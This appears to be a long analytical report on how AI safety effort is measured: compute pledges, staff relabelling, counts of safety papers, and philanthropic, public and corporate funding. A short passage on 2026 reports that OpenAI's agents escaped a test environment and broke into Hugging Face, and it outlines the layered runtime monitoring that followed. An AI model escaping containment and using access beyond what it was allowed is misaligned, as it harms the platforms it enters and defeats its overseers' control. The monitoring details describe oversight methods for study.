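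A share of 1 to 2 per cent in the first year does not strictly contradict the weakest reading of the pledge. OpenAI could have been planning to provide most of the compute in 2026 and 2027, which would have made some sense, since the automated researcher meant to use it did not yet exist. But OpenAI refused the team's requests for compute, which left it unable to run experiments it had planned, and a company that intended to give the team far more later had little reason to refuse small amounts in the meantime. OpenAI could also argue that other teams' alignment work counted towards the total. Since it set no yearly targets and published no accounts, nobody outside could have proved a breach before July 2027, by which time the team would have been gone for three years.

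### A fixed share for safety

Some researchers want every large developer to devote a set proportion of its resources to safety. In the best-known proposal, published in Science in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least one third. This is a share of the current budget, so the amount for safety would grow with capability research, as in the first row of the table. It would cover all of a company's safety work, including work on unfairness and other everyday harms, while OpenAI's 20 per cent was for superintelligence alone.

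In Gan's illustrative company, capability research gets 50 per cent of the compute and safety research gets 5 per cent, so safety has 9 per cent of the research total. To reach a third of that total, the company would have to raise safety to about 18 per cent of its compute and cut capability research to about 37 per cent. If the rule covered all its compute, including what customers use, safety would need 33 per cent. If the rule did not specify which total to use, the company could choose between these targets and would presumably choose the smaller.

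The company could also comply without changing any of its research. It could relabel about 13 points of capability research as safety, starting with borderline projects such as RLHF or work on reliability. Or it could reclassify 40 of its 50 points of capability research as product development. That would leave only 15 points of research in total, and the unchanged 5 points for safety would be exactly a third.

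Staff are just as easy to relabel. In August 2026, Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* described several jobs at AI companies whose only connection to safety was communicating about it. For example, OpenAI had advertised for someone to "shape and execute" how it presented its technical safety work to the public. The work may be useful, and some of it would involve explaining what remains uncertain. But a quota that counted everyone with safety in the job description would include both the researchers and the person publicising their results.

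Any count of safety work therefore depends on who classifies it. The company knows best what each project is for, but it has an interest in how the work is classified. An outsider who relies on public material has little information, and if money or reputation depended on a method like Finke's, a company could raise its score by changing its titles. An auditor inside the company could look at project plans and compute records. Governments that give tax relief for research already use definitions and inspections of this kind to stop firms from claiming for ordinary business costs.

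An auditor would still need a rule for work that serves both safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test of safety relative to capability is one candidate, but its result is often unclear until a project is finished, and the budget has to be set before the project starts. Counting mixed projects at half their cost would be simpler but arbitrary. Whatever the rule, an auditor could make relabelling easier to see by applying the same categories to earlier years. If safety spending doubled only because existing work was relabelled, the revised figures for the previous year would double too.

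Anyone who proposes a fixed share of compute for safety research also needs a reason for choosing that number. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace in which 72 per cent of 1,580 AI researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Like the 2023 survey, it doesn't establish how much more. The right share also depends on how much a company's safety researchers could do with the extra compute. A fifth of a frontier company's compute might have been more than a team of 25 people could use in its first year, but less than they needed if they had succeeded in building thousands of automated researchers.

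A fixed share is easier to defend as a commitment that outsiders can check. Without a number, a company can always say that safety is a priority. OpenAI's pledge gave reporters something to compare with what the team received, although it was too vague to show whether the company had kept it. A better pledge would specify in advance the total from which the share is taken, the period it covers and how it is calculated. It would also require the company to publish the result every quarter, when it already sets its compute budget.

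### What the companies changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute it needed. Anthropic saw no need to pause.

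Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the new figure is the extra compute needed to monitor a model while it runs, as a share of the compute needed to run the model. The figure varies with the task, and it is not a fifth of OpenAI's chips or of its research. Detectors that use little compute first examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Suspicious cases go to AI agents, and then to more powerful ones if necessary. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, both during reinforcement learning and in tests where models use tools. It monitors all use of its newer model, Astra.

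The share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much of its work is monitored. If a quarter of its original compute is monitored, the extra fifth adds 5 units for every 100 of original compute, and monitoring takes 4.8 per cent of the new total. If everything is monitored, it takes 16.7 per cent. Either could be a large sum of money for a company of OpenAI's size. But that money pays for running a safeguard, while the 2023 pledge was for research into safeguards that did not yet exist. Adding the two together would make the safety budget larger without adding any alignment research.

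OpenAI also stopped Astra's reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Xataka. A pause like this narrows the gap by slowing capability work. It would not appear in a count of safety staff, and it might even lower a company's measured safety compute if the safety team had been studying the run that stopped. But for anyone who accepts the race argument, two weeks without capability training could matter more than a few extra researchers.

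Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found there in March. A count as broad as Glass.ai's could therefore more than double, while a narrow count of alignment researchers would not change. ETO's definition would include most of the reliability work and exclude most of the privacy work. Security is harder to classify. Preventing outsiders from stealing a model, or a model's agents from leaving their test environment, is directly relevant to catastrophic risk, but every software company has to protect its customers' accounts.

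The transfer still changes the work the engineers do, not just its label, and takes them away from products. Its effect on the gap depends on how long they stay and which of the three areas they joined. If most of them work on reliability and return to products after a few months, Anthropic will have repaired its services without adding much to safety research. If a large share stay in security, the company will be better able to contain its own models, even though its alignment team will be no bigger.

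Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessments inside the company. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, under rules that cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Auditing how OpenAI divides its staff and compute is a different task, but assessors who can talk to employees on site are much better placed than someone reading LinkedIn profiles to find out whether a safety team gets the chips it asks for.

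## Counting AI safety papers

Papers are easier to count than staff or computing power, because anyone can look them up. Even so, two projects' headline figures for safety's share of AI research differ by a factor of four. ETO put the share at about 2 per cent for 2018 to 2023, while a 2026 study of three leading machine learning conferences found 8.3 per cent in that year's papers. The two projects defined safety differently, drew papers from different sources and covered different years.

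### ETO's broad count

ETO's definition is deliberately broad. It covers robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, as well as tests of systems already in use, training for users and developers, and research on AI systems that work alongside people. A paper on why a hospital's image classifier fails on scans from a new machine would count. A research agenda for controlling superhuman AI probably wouldn't, because ETO normally excludes research agendas. A paper on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments wouldn't count either, because the harm is too indirect.

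ETO applied the definition to a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints (papers that researchers post online before or without peer review). According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. ETO then developed 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and used them to roughly label a larger set of articles. It trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the database.

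ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew 312 per cent over the period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315 per cent, and also a 2 per cent share.

In 2026 ETO extended its data to cover 2019 to 2024. It now lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21 per cent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. The total number of AI articles also has to be inferred from a percentage. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10 per cent of English-language AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles and a safety share of 2.8 per cent. More directly, ETO lists 459,932 AI articles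 with a Chinese author, 25 per cent of the total, which implies about 1.85 million AI articles and a safety share of 3.0 per cent. Both shares are rough calculations from rounded percentages, not ETO's own estimates.

The rise from 2 to 3 per cent between editions is poor evidence of growth. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30 per cent of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The new edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, which should have raised that number because American output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. ETO had improved its database in the meantime, including its data on authors' affiliations, so some of the difference between editions must come from changes to the database.

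Figures within the new edition are better evidence that the share is rising. From 2019 to 2024, American safety articles grew by 66 per cent and American AI articles by 35 per cent. In China they grew by 365 and 119 per cent, and in India by 1,481 and 212 per cent. Over the whole period, safety made up 4.5 per cent of American AI articles and 1.5 per cent of Chinese ones. If growth was steady, the shares in 2024 alone were about 5.0 and 1.9 per cent. When safety grows faster than the rest of AI, its share pooled over six years is lower than its share in the latest year. This helps explain why ETO twice reported growth of over 300 per cent but a share of 2 per cent both times.

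The classifier also makes mistakes. In ETO's test, 73 per cent of the articles it labelled as safety were about safety, and it found 80 per cent of the safety articles. Those two errors nearly cancel in the count, giving about 1,090 labelled articles for every 1,000 genuine ones. But ETO drew some of its hand-marked articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety articles are much more common than in AI research as a whole. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1 per cent of ordinary AI articles, it would add about 18,000 false positives, a third of the new total. People also found the task hard. When a second researcher independently marked 256 of the articles, the two researchers agreed on only 75 per cent.

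### Papers at three conferences

The conference study covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on frontier models and misalignment, so it excludes much of what ETO counts, such as research on bias or on the reliability of ordinary systems.

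| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The researchers collected the data before NeurIPS 2026 took place, so the 999 safety papers are not a full year's total. Another 5,000 papers from NeurIPS would add about 400 safety papers at the same share. The 8.3 per cent should still be comparable with earlier years, because the three conferences have similar safety shares.

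A separate count found similar results. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers during that period. The two counts aren't fully independent, because 59 per cent of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences and both projects had a language model judge titles and abstracts against a similarly narrow definition. Their agreement still suggests that the rise doesn't depend on one model or one set of instructions.

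### Why the shares differ

Most of the difference between 2 and 8 per cent comes from the dates. For 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's latest data, the conference study found 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9 per cent. ETO's data imply 3 per cent for the same years, and the conference study's lower share is expected because its definition is narrower. Its 8 per cent figure is higher than ETO's only because the study also covers 2025 and 2026 and reports each year separately.

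How safety is defined affects the trend as well as the level, and the rise in the table disappears under a broad definition. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), covers the same three conferences but uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. These made up between 7.6 and 8 per cent of accepted papers at each conference in 2025, a proportion that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

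One likely reason is that machine learning researchers turned from narrow models to highly capable ones. Under Silva's definitions, research on the robustness of a narrow model belongs to reliability, while research on securing a highly capable model belongs to safety. A researcher who tricked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 could therefore have moved from reliability to safety while doing much the same kind of work. The sharpest rise in the table, from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent, came in 2024, when many of the papers would have dated from the year or so after ChatGPT's release. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the newer topics, such as deception by AI models, hardly existed in 2019. The broad count may also understate recent growth, because it relies on a list of keywords made for fairness and privacy. A paper on training a model to follow its developer's intentions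 might use none of them.

The choice of venue also affects the safety share. ETO's 1.85 million articles include a lot of applied work, and many were written by people who would never submit to ICLR. Excluding the nearly 200,000 articles on medicine would raise the safety share from 3.0 to about 3.4 per cent, assuming few of them are also safety articles. The total number of AI publications is uncertain as well. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 in 2024, but only within computer science, while ETO's total averages more than 300,000 a year.

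The 2 per cent figure still holds for English-language research from 2018 to 2023, on a broad definition of safety, but it is out of date as a description of AI research now. ETO's own newer data imply about 3 per cent for a period that ended in 2024, and the share was probably still rising then. At the leading machine learning conferences, safety takes up about a twelfth of the programme even on a narrow definition. None of these figures gives the ratio of safety work to capability work, because many of the other papers aren't capability work either.

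### Who writes the papers

The conference study also searched the full texts of safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the share also fell in later years. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text the study retrieved for the whole period, about 600 had a link, including 150 of the 954 from 2026. The share was therefore about a third before 2026 and less than a sixth in 2026.

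Papers linked to an organisation rose from 5 to 150 a year, and papers without a link rose from 4 to about 800. The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of links, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the growth has therefore come from people whom a headcount of safety organisations, like McAleese's, would leave out. This supports the readers who told him that he was missing many academics, although people who write a safety paper may not work on safety full time. A university group may write one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and spend the rest of the year on something else.

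The growth could mean that ordinary machine learning researchers now take safety seriously. It could also mean that most of them study large language models, and that jailbreaks are an attractive topic because anyone with access to a chatbot can test them and measure the result. Others can use the research either way, but the researchers' motives would matter if funding or fashion changed, since those who came for a convenient topic would be quicker to leave.

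The dedicated organisations still contribute heavily to some of the work. MATS, the training programme, led 48 papers, Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. The researchers warn that they credited Mila more generously than the companies. When they counted every paper with at least one author from an organisation, Google DeepMind had 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the second most frequent, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. The linked part of the field therefore depends heavily on one donor, while the much larger unlinked part presumably relies on university and government money, which the search did not track.

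### What the papers are about

Safety research at these conferences is concentrated in a few topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are on interpretability (trying to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) and 457 are on alignment training. Together these two topics make up 48 per cent of the papers. Another 298 deal with adversarial robustness, 286 with red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), 199 with safeguards and 164 with scalable oversight (the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check).

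By contrast, there are 34 papers on scheming and deception, 9 on control, 3 on biological risk and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to study it. These topics are among those most closely tied to catastrophic risk, so someone worried mainly about losing control of AI might consider the relevant literature much smaller than 8 per cent suggests.

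The counting method partly explains the small numbers. Each paper was counted under only one topic, so a paper that used interpretability tools on a model organism may have been counted under interpretability. Work on newer topics also tends to appear first as preprints, reports and blog posts. But even if the true number of model-organism papers were ten times higher, it would be 50, less than a tenth of the number on interpretability.

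Silva finds that only 11 per cent of the safety papers in that count mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, and 94 per cent rely on automated metrics. Silva argues that the narrow definition of safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as merely bias. The sorting explains part of this result, because each paper could go in only one class and research on discrimination belonged under ethics. The sorting does less to explain the heavy reliance on automated metrics, because a researcher could study how a safeguard treats different groups of users, or how it works after release, and still be doing safety research.

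### What the counts leave out

Conference counts leave out preprints, workshop papers and rejected submissions. The three conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions. If they accept safety papers at the same rate, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions, and many of the rejected ones may survive only as preprints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which studies collaboration between the two fields, leaves out preprints because finding all the relevant ones would have required following links between papers or authors, which would have distorted a study of those links.

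ETO includes preprints, but it draws on scholarly databases, which are unlikely to hold much of what safety researchers publish on forums and company blogs. This omission probably matters more for safety than for most of AI, because the field developed partly outside universities and its researchers still post much of their work online without submitting it to a journal or conference.

The counts also miss research that companies keep private, which probably contains a smaller share of safety work than the research they publish. ETO's data are consistent with this. On its broad definition, safety accounts for 7 per cent of AI articles from Microsoft and Meta and 9 per cent from IBM, compared with 3 per cent of AI research as a whole. But these companies also sell AI to businesses that want reliable and explainable systems, which could also explain their higher shares.

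Articles published only in Chinese are missing from both counts. Adding them would increase the number of safety papers but could lower safety's share. If 1.5 per cent of them were about safety, as with China's English-language articles, the overall share would fall below 3 per cent. China's share may be changing quickly. At six AI conferences, Stanford HAI counted 812 responsible-AI papers from China in 2025, up from 322 in 2024, and 394 from the United States, down from 788. A reversal that large in one year could partly come from the affiliation data, but it is a reason not to rely on ETO's ranking for 2019 to 2024.

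Finally, the counts give every paper the same weight, whether it introduces a method that the whole industry adopts or a slight variation on a known jailbreak. Citations are one way to adjust for this. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations each, against 16 for AI articles generally, so a field with 2 per cent of the articles had about 3.5 per cent of the citations. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and a paper can be popular without making any system safer. The conference study's researchers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they left this out because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it too.

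## Counting the money spent on AI safety

Charitable grants are the best-documented part of AI safety spending, because several of the largest funders publish lists of them. These grants add up to about $566 million in 2025 and may exceed $1.8 billion in 2026. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, but they publish much less about their spending.

### The early counts

Sebastian Farquhar made one of the first estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), adding up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He found $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014 almost all of it went to two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. He forecast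 $10.5 million for 2017 but called this a very loose guess.

Farquhar tried to count money in the year it was spent, not the year a donor announced it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, awarded a round of grants in 2015, but he assumed the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He put the cost of a company researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. A researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could therefore cost about ten times as much in his figures while doing similar work. Several key researchers had made such moves, so the field's output may have grown more slowly than its spending.

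The 80,000 Hours figure of $50 million for 2020 is nearly five times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated in January 2025, put the 2024 total at $111.2 million. He counted only research on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, gave $63.6 million of that total, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which then mainly distributed money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million.

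Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports a far higher figure for its 2024 funding than McAleese's $63.6 million. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million that year for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Using that figure raises McAleese's total for 2024 from $111 million to $216 million. Coefficient may have included grants missing from its public database, or projects that McAleese would not have called safety research. Either way, anyone who compares his $111 million with a total for 2025 will greatly overstate the growth.

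### The total for 2025 and 2026

The most complete current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people publicly propose projects and donors choose which to support. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last row is their total, which Manifund does not calculate.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
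|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's $409 million comes from two public lists of grants. One covers its fund for transformative AI ($324 million), and the other covers a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk ($85 million), which may include grants that have little to do with AI. The lists also omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. For 2025, Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is more than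 the list shows for its whole AI fund. The true figure could therefore be somewhat above or below $409 million, but Coefficient would still be by far the largest funder.

The 2026 column is much less certain. Coefficient says it is on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August, yet its public lists showed about $287 million for the year by mid-October. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. That programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas, which include animal welfare. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has removed the page stating its $200 million target,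 and estimates of its giving this year run as high as $350 million. If these three and Astralis each reach only half the amount in the table, the total falls to about $1.5 billion.

Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. A reader of McAleese's overview expected Open Philanthropy to give $80 million in 2024 and the Future of Life Institute to give $30 million. When McAleese checked the grant data, he found that Open Philanthropy had given $63.6 million and estimated that the Future of Life Institute had given $5 million.

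Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient has given money to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund is spending much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. But BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor together account for only $68 million of the 2026 total, so removing all four would lower it by less than 4 per cent.

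Adding recipients' announcements would cause much more double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters of one research organisation, and their grants are probably already in the table.

The table also mixes money for one year with money for several. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A total based on commitments includes all of that money in the year of the decision, whereas Farquhar would have counted it in the years the organisations spent it.

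As a rough check, dividing $566 million by McAleese's headcount of 1,100 gives about $515,000 per person in 2025, although the headcount includes company and government staff whom these donors do not pay. If the headcount grew by 21 per cent in 2026, the expected total for that year would come to about $1.4 million per person. Few non-profits spend that much per person, so much of the 2026 money is probably for compute, later years, or people McAleese did not count.

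### Public money

Public spending is harder to add up because announcements often combine several years and several donors. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. It was unclear how many years the money was for, so the reader who drew up the 2024 forecast counted $20 million of it for that year.

The institute's Alignment Project, which pays for independent research, has more than £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports that the company contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. Counting the whole fund as British public money would therefore misclassify corporate donations and count some philanthropic grants twice.

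In the United States, a draft bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, $100 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats planned to oppose the bill strongly and that the Republican leadership was sceptical. Because the $100 million is only proposed, it shouldn't be counted in current spending.

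The European AI Office enforces the law. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, expected that in August 2026 the office would become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI. Inspecting companies may prevent harm, but much of the office's budget will pay for lawyers and administrators, and a count of research spending should leave that spending out.

A generous estimate is that each of the three bodies spends $100 million a year on work that counts as AI safety. This is probably too high, since McAleese found only about 50 people at the British institute and 50 at the European office. Adding this $300 million would raise the 2025 total by about half, to $866 million, and the 2026 total by about 16 per cent.

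University research could add more than these specialised bodies. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety in each of 2023 and 2024, although Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million. British funders announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI in 2022, with responsible and trustworthy AI as one of several priorities. McAleese cites an estimate that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and is behind much of the philanthropic money. That would double the total, but the estimate discounts research that bears only indirectly on advanced AI, such as work on robustness. With a different discount, the estimate could be several times larger or smaller.

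### Why company budgets cannot simply be added

McAleese tried to include the companies by estimating what their safety teams would cost as non-profits. He multiplied the number of safety researchers at each of four companies by their average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. This gave $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. He thought this estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends much more on compute than a non-profit.

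The total depends almost entirely on the number of people and the cost of each. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies. They would cost $112 million a year at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, and $373 million at $1 million each. At $3 million each, which is conceivable for researchers who run large experiments, they would cost about $1.1 billion, nearly twice the philanthropic total for 2025.

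Even a company that published its accounts would have to decide how much of a shared cost to count as safety spending. OpenAI, for example, describes much of its safety work as closely tied to building and releasing models. It says it invests heavily in alignment but gives no figure. Including company safety work would narrow the gap between safety and capability spending, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

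### The spending ratio

By a Financial Times count, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. The philanthropic totals come to about $1 for every $720 of that spending in 2025 and $1 for every $390 in 2026. The ratio of capital expenditure to philanthropy would fall by almost half, even though the companies planned to spend 77 per cent more, because donors expected to more than triple their giving. It would fall less if the uncertain 2026 grants don't arrive.

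These ratios are rough because data centres last for years and also serve customers, and some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses. The table shows the effect of spreading the cost of each year's purchases evenly over five years and counting half of the resulting yearly cost as support for capability research, the share in Gan's illustrative company.

| Compared with philanthropic grants | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
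|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure of the four companies | 1 to 720 | 1 to 390 |
| One year's use of that year's purchases | 1 to 145 | 1 to 78 |
| Half of that yearly use, for capability research | 1 to 72 | 1 to 39 |

The lower rows omit the cost of equipment bought in earlier years, and including it would widen the gap. They also omit salaries and capital spending by other companies. But adding everything OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute would count some chips twice, once when Microsoft or Amazon buys them and again when OpenAI or Anthropic rents them.

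It would be better to compare safety spending with the frontier companies' own research spending, including salaries and the compute for experiments and training, though that is difficult to establish from outside. If research spending came to $20 billion in 2025, the ratio of philanthropic grants to it would be about 1 to 35, and if it came to $60 billion, about 1 to 106. Adding company safety staff to the safety total at $1 million each would change these ratios to about 1 to 21 and 1 to 64. These dollar amounts are assumptions, but any plausible research budget gives a much smaller gap than the capital expenditure of four very large companies does.

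Cari Tuna, who funds Coefficient with her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, told Forbes India that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. That is true if all the new data centres count as capability work. Readers who take the figure as the size of the research budget will overestimate how far behind safety researchers are.

People also often quote a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between spending on capability and spending on safety. Its origin is unclear, and the known totals don't support it. At that ratio, the $566 million spent on safety in 2025 would imply $5.7 trillion for capability, and even McAleese's $111.2 million for 2024 would imply $1.1 trillion. The 80,000 Hours estimate of $50 million for safety in 2020 would imply $500 billion, but Hilton wrote only that billions were spent on capability.

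Counting only a very narrow kind of safety spending can give a ratio close to 10,000. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was about 11,000 times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million), but that compares a single research fund with nearly everything the four companies built or bought.

In 2017, a contributor to the forum thread *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend* estimated that AI research received about 100 times as much funding as AI safety research. Applied to Farquhar's figure for 2016, that ratio implies only about $660 million for AI research, which seems too low for every university and company in the world, so the true ratio was probably higher. For 2025, 100 to 1 is within the range that the closer denominators give.

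### The case that the field is well funded

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped the same money and sees a well-funded movement. In November 2025, Fortune reported her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She documented hundreds of groups that wanted advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

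Her map of October 2026 raises the total to $2.879 billion, which combines money donors gave in past years with money they are projected to give. Because this total covers many years of grants, it can't be compared directly with the companies' capital expenditure of $725 billion, which is for one year. Dividing the expenditure by her total would give a misleading ratio of about 250 to 1.

The critic's figure is plausible as a cumulative total. Manifund's estimates for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to $2.4 billion. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* introduced a database of AI safety funding that already listed $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund, which runs the database, warns that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Still, people who want the field to grow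 have counted as much money as the critic did.

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the money with. Weiss-Blatt is interested in political influence. A few hundred million dollars a year can pay for a great deal of research, campaigning and policy advice, and could make safety groups influential in a legislature even if AI companies spend hundreds of times as much on chips. The industry's spending on lobbying and public relations would be a better comparison for that purpose. Judging whether researchers can keep up with new models requires a different comparison, one that excludes most of the campaigning.

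A larger estimate from a hostile source is much less credible. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, an American political group. According to the article, donors around Coefficient have spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The blog calls this claim deceptive. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, much of it for global health, so the $5.9 billion probably includes large sums unrelated to AI. The New York Post article puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

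### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient supplied 72 per cent of the money in Manifund's 2025 figures and will probably supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Tuna and Moskovitz also give through other routes. Moskovitz is providing $29 million, nearly half, of SFF's main 2026 round and is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz provided more than $200 million that year. Coefficient's total giving was over $1 billion, so the couple's foundation and related funds supplied roughly four-fifths. If the same proportion applied to AI, the couple provided about 58 per cent of all the philanthropic money in the 2025 table. Their true share is probably higher, because the outside donors whom Forbes India describes mostly joined funds for reducing lead exposure and promoting economic growth.

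The field has already lost one large donor. McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August. Nothing suggests that Coefficient is at similar risk, but a decision to give less could do comparable damage. If Coefficient had halved its AI giving in 2025, the field would have lost $205 million, more than all the other funders in the table gave combined.

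Coefficient's judgement also shapes which research happens. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions and lets people with relevant expertise make them. But if Coefficient's staff underrate a line of research, a large project has few other places to seek funding, since the next largest funder in 2025 gave only $60 million. SFF uses twelve part-time recommenders and Lightcone Commons fifteen evaluators, so people with different opinions can support different projects. Their budgets are much smaller, though, and Moskovitz now supplies part of both.

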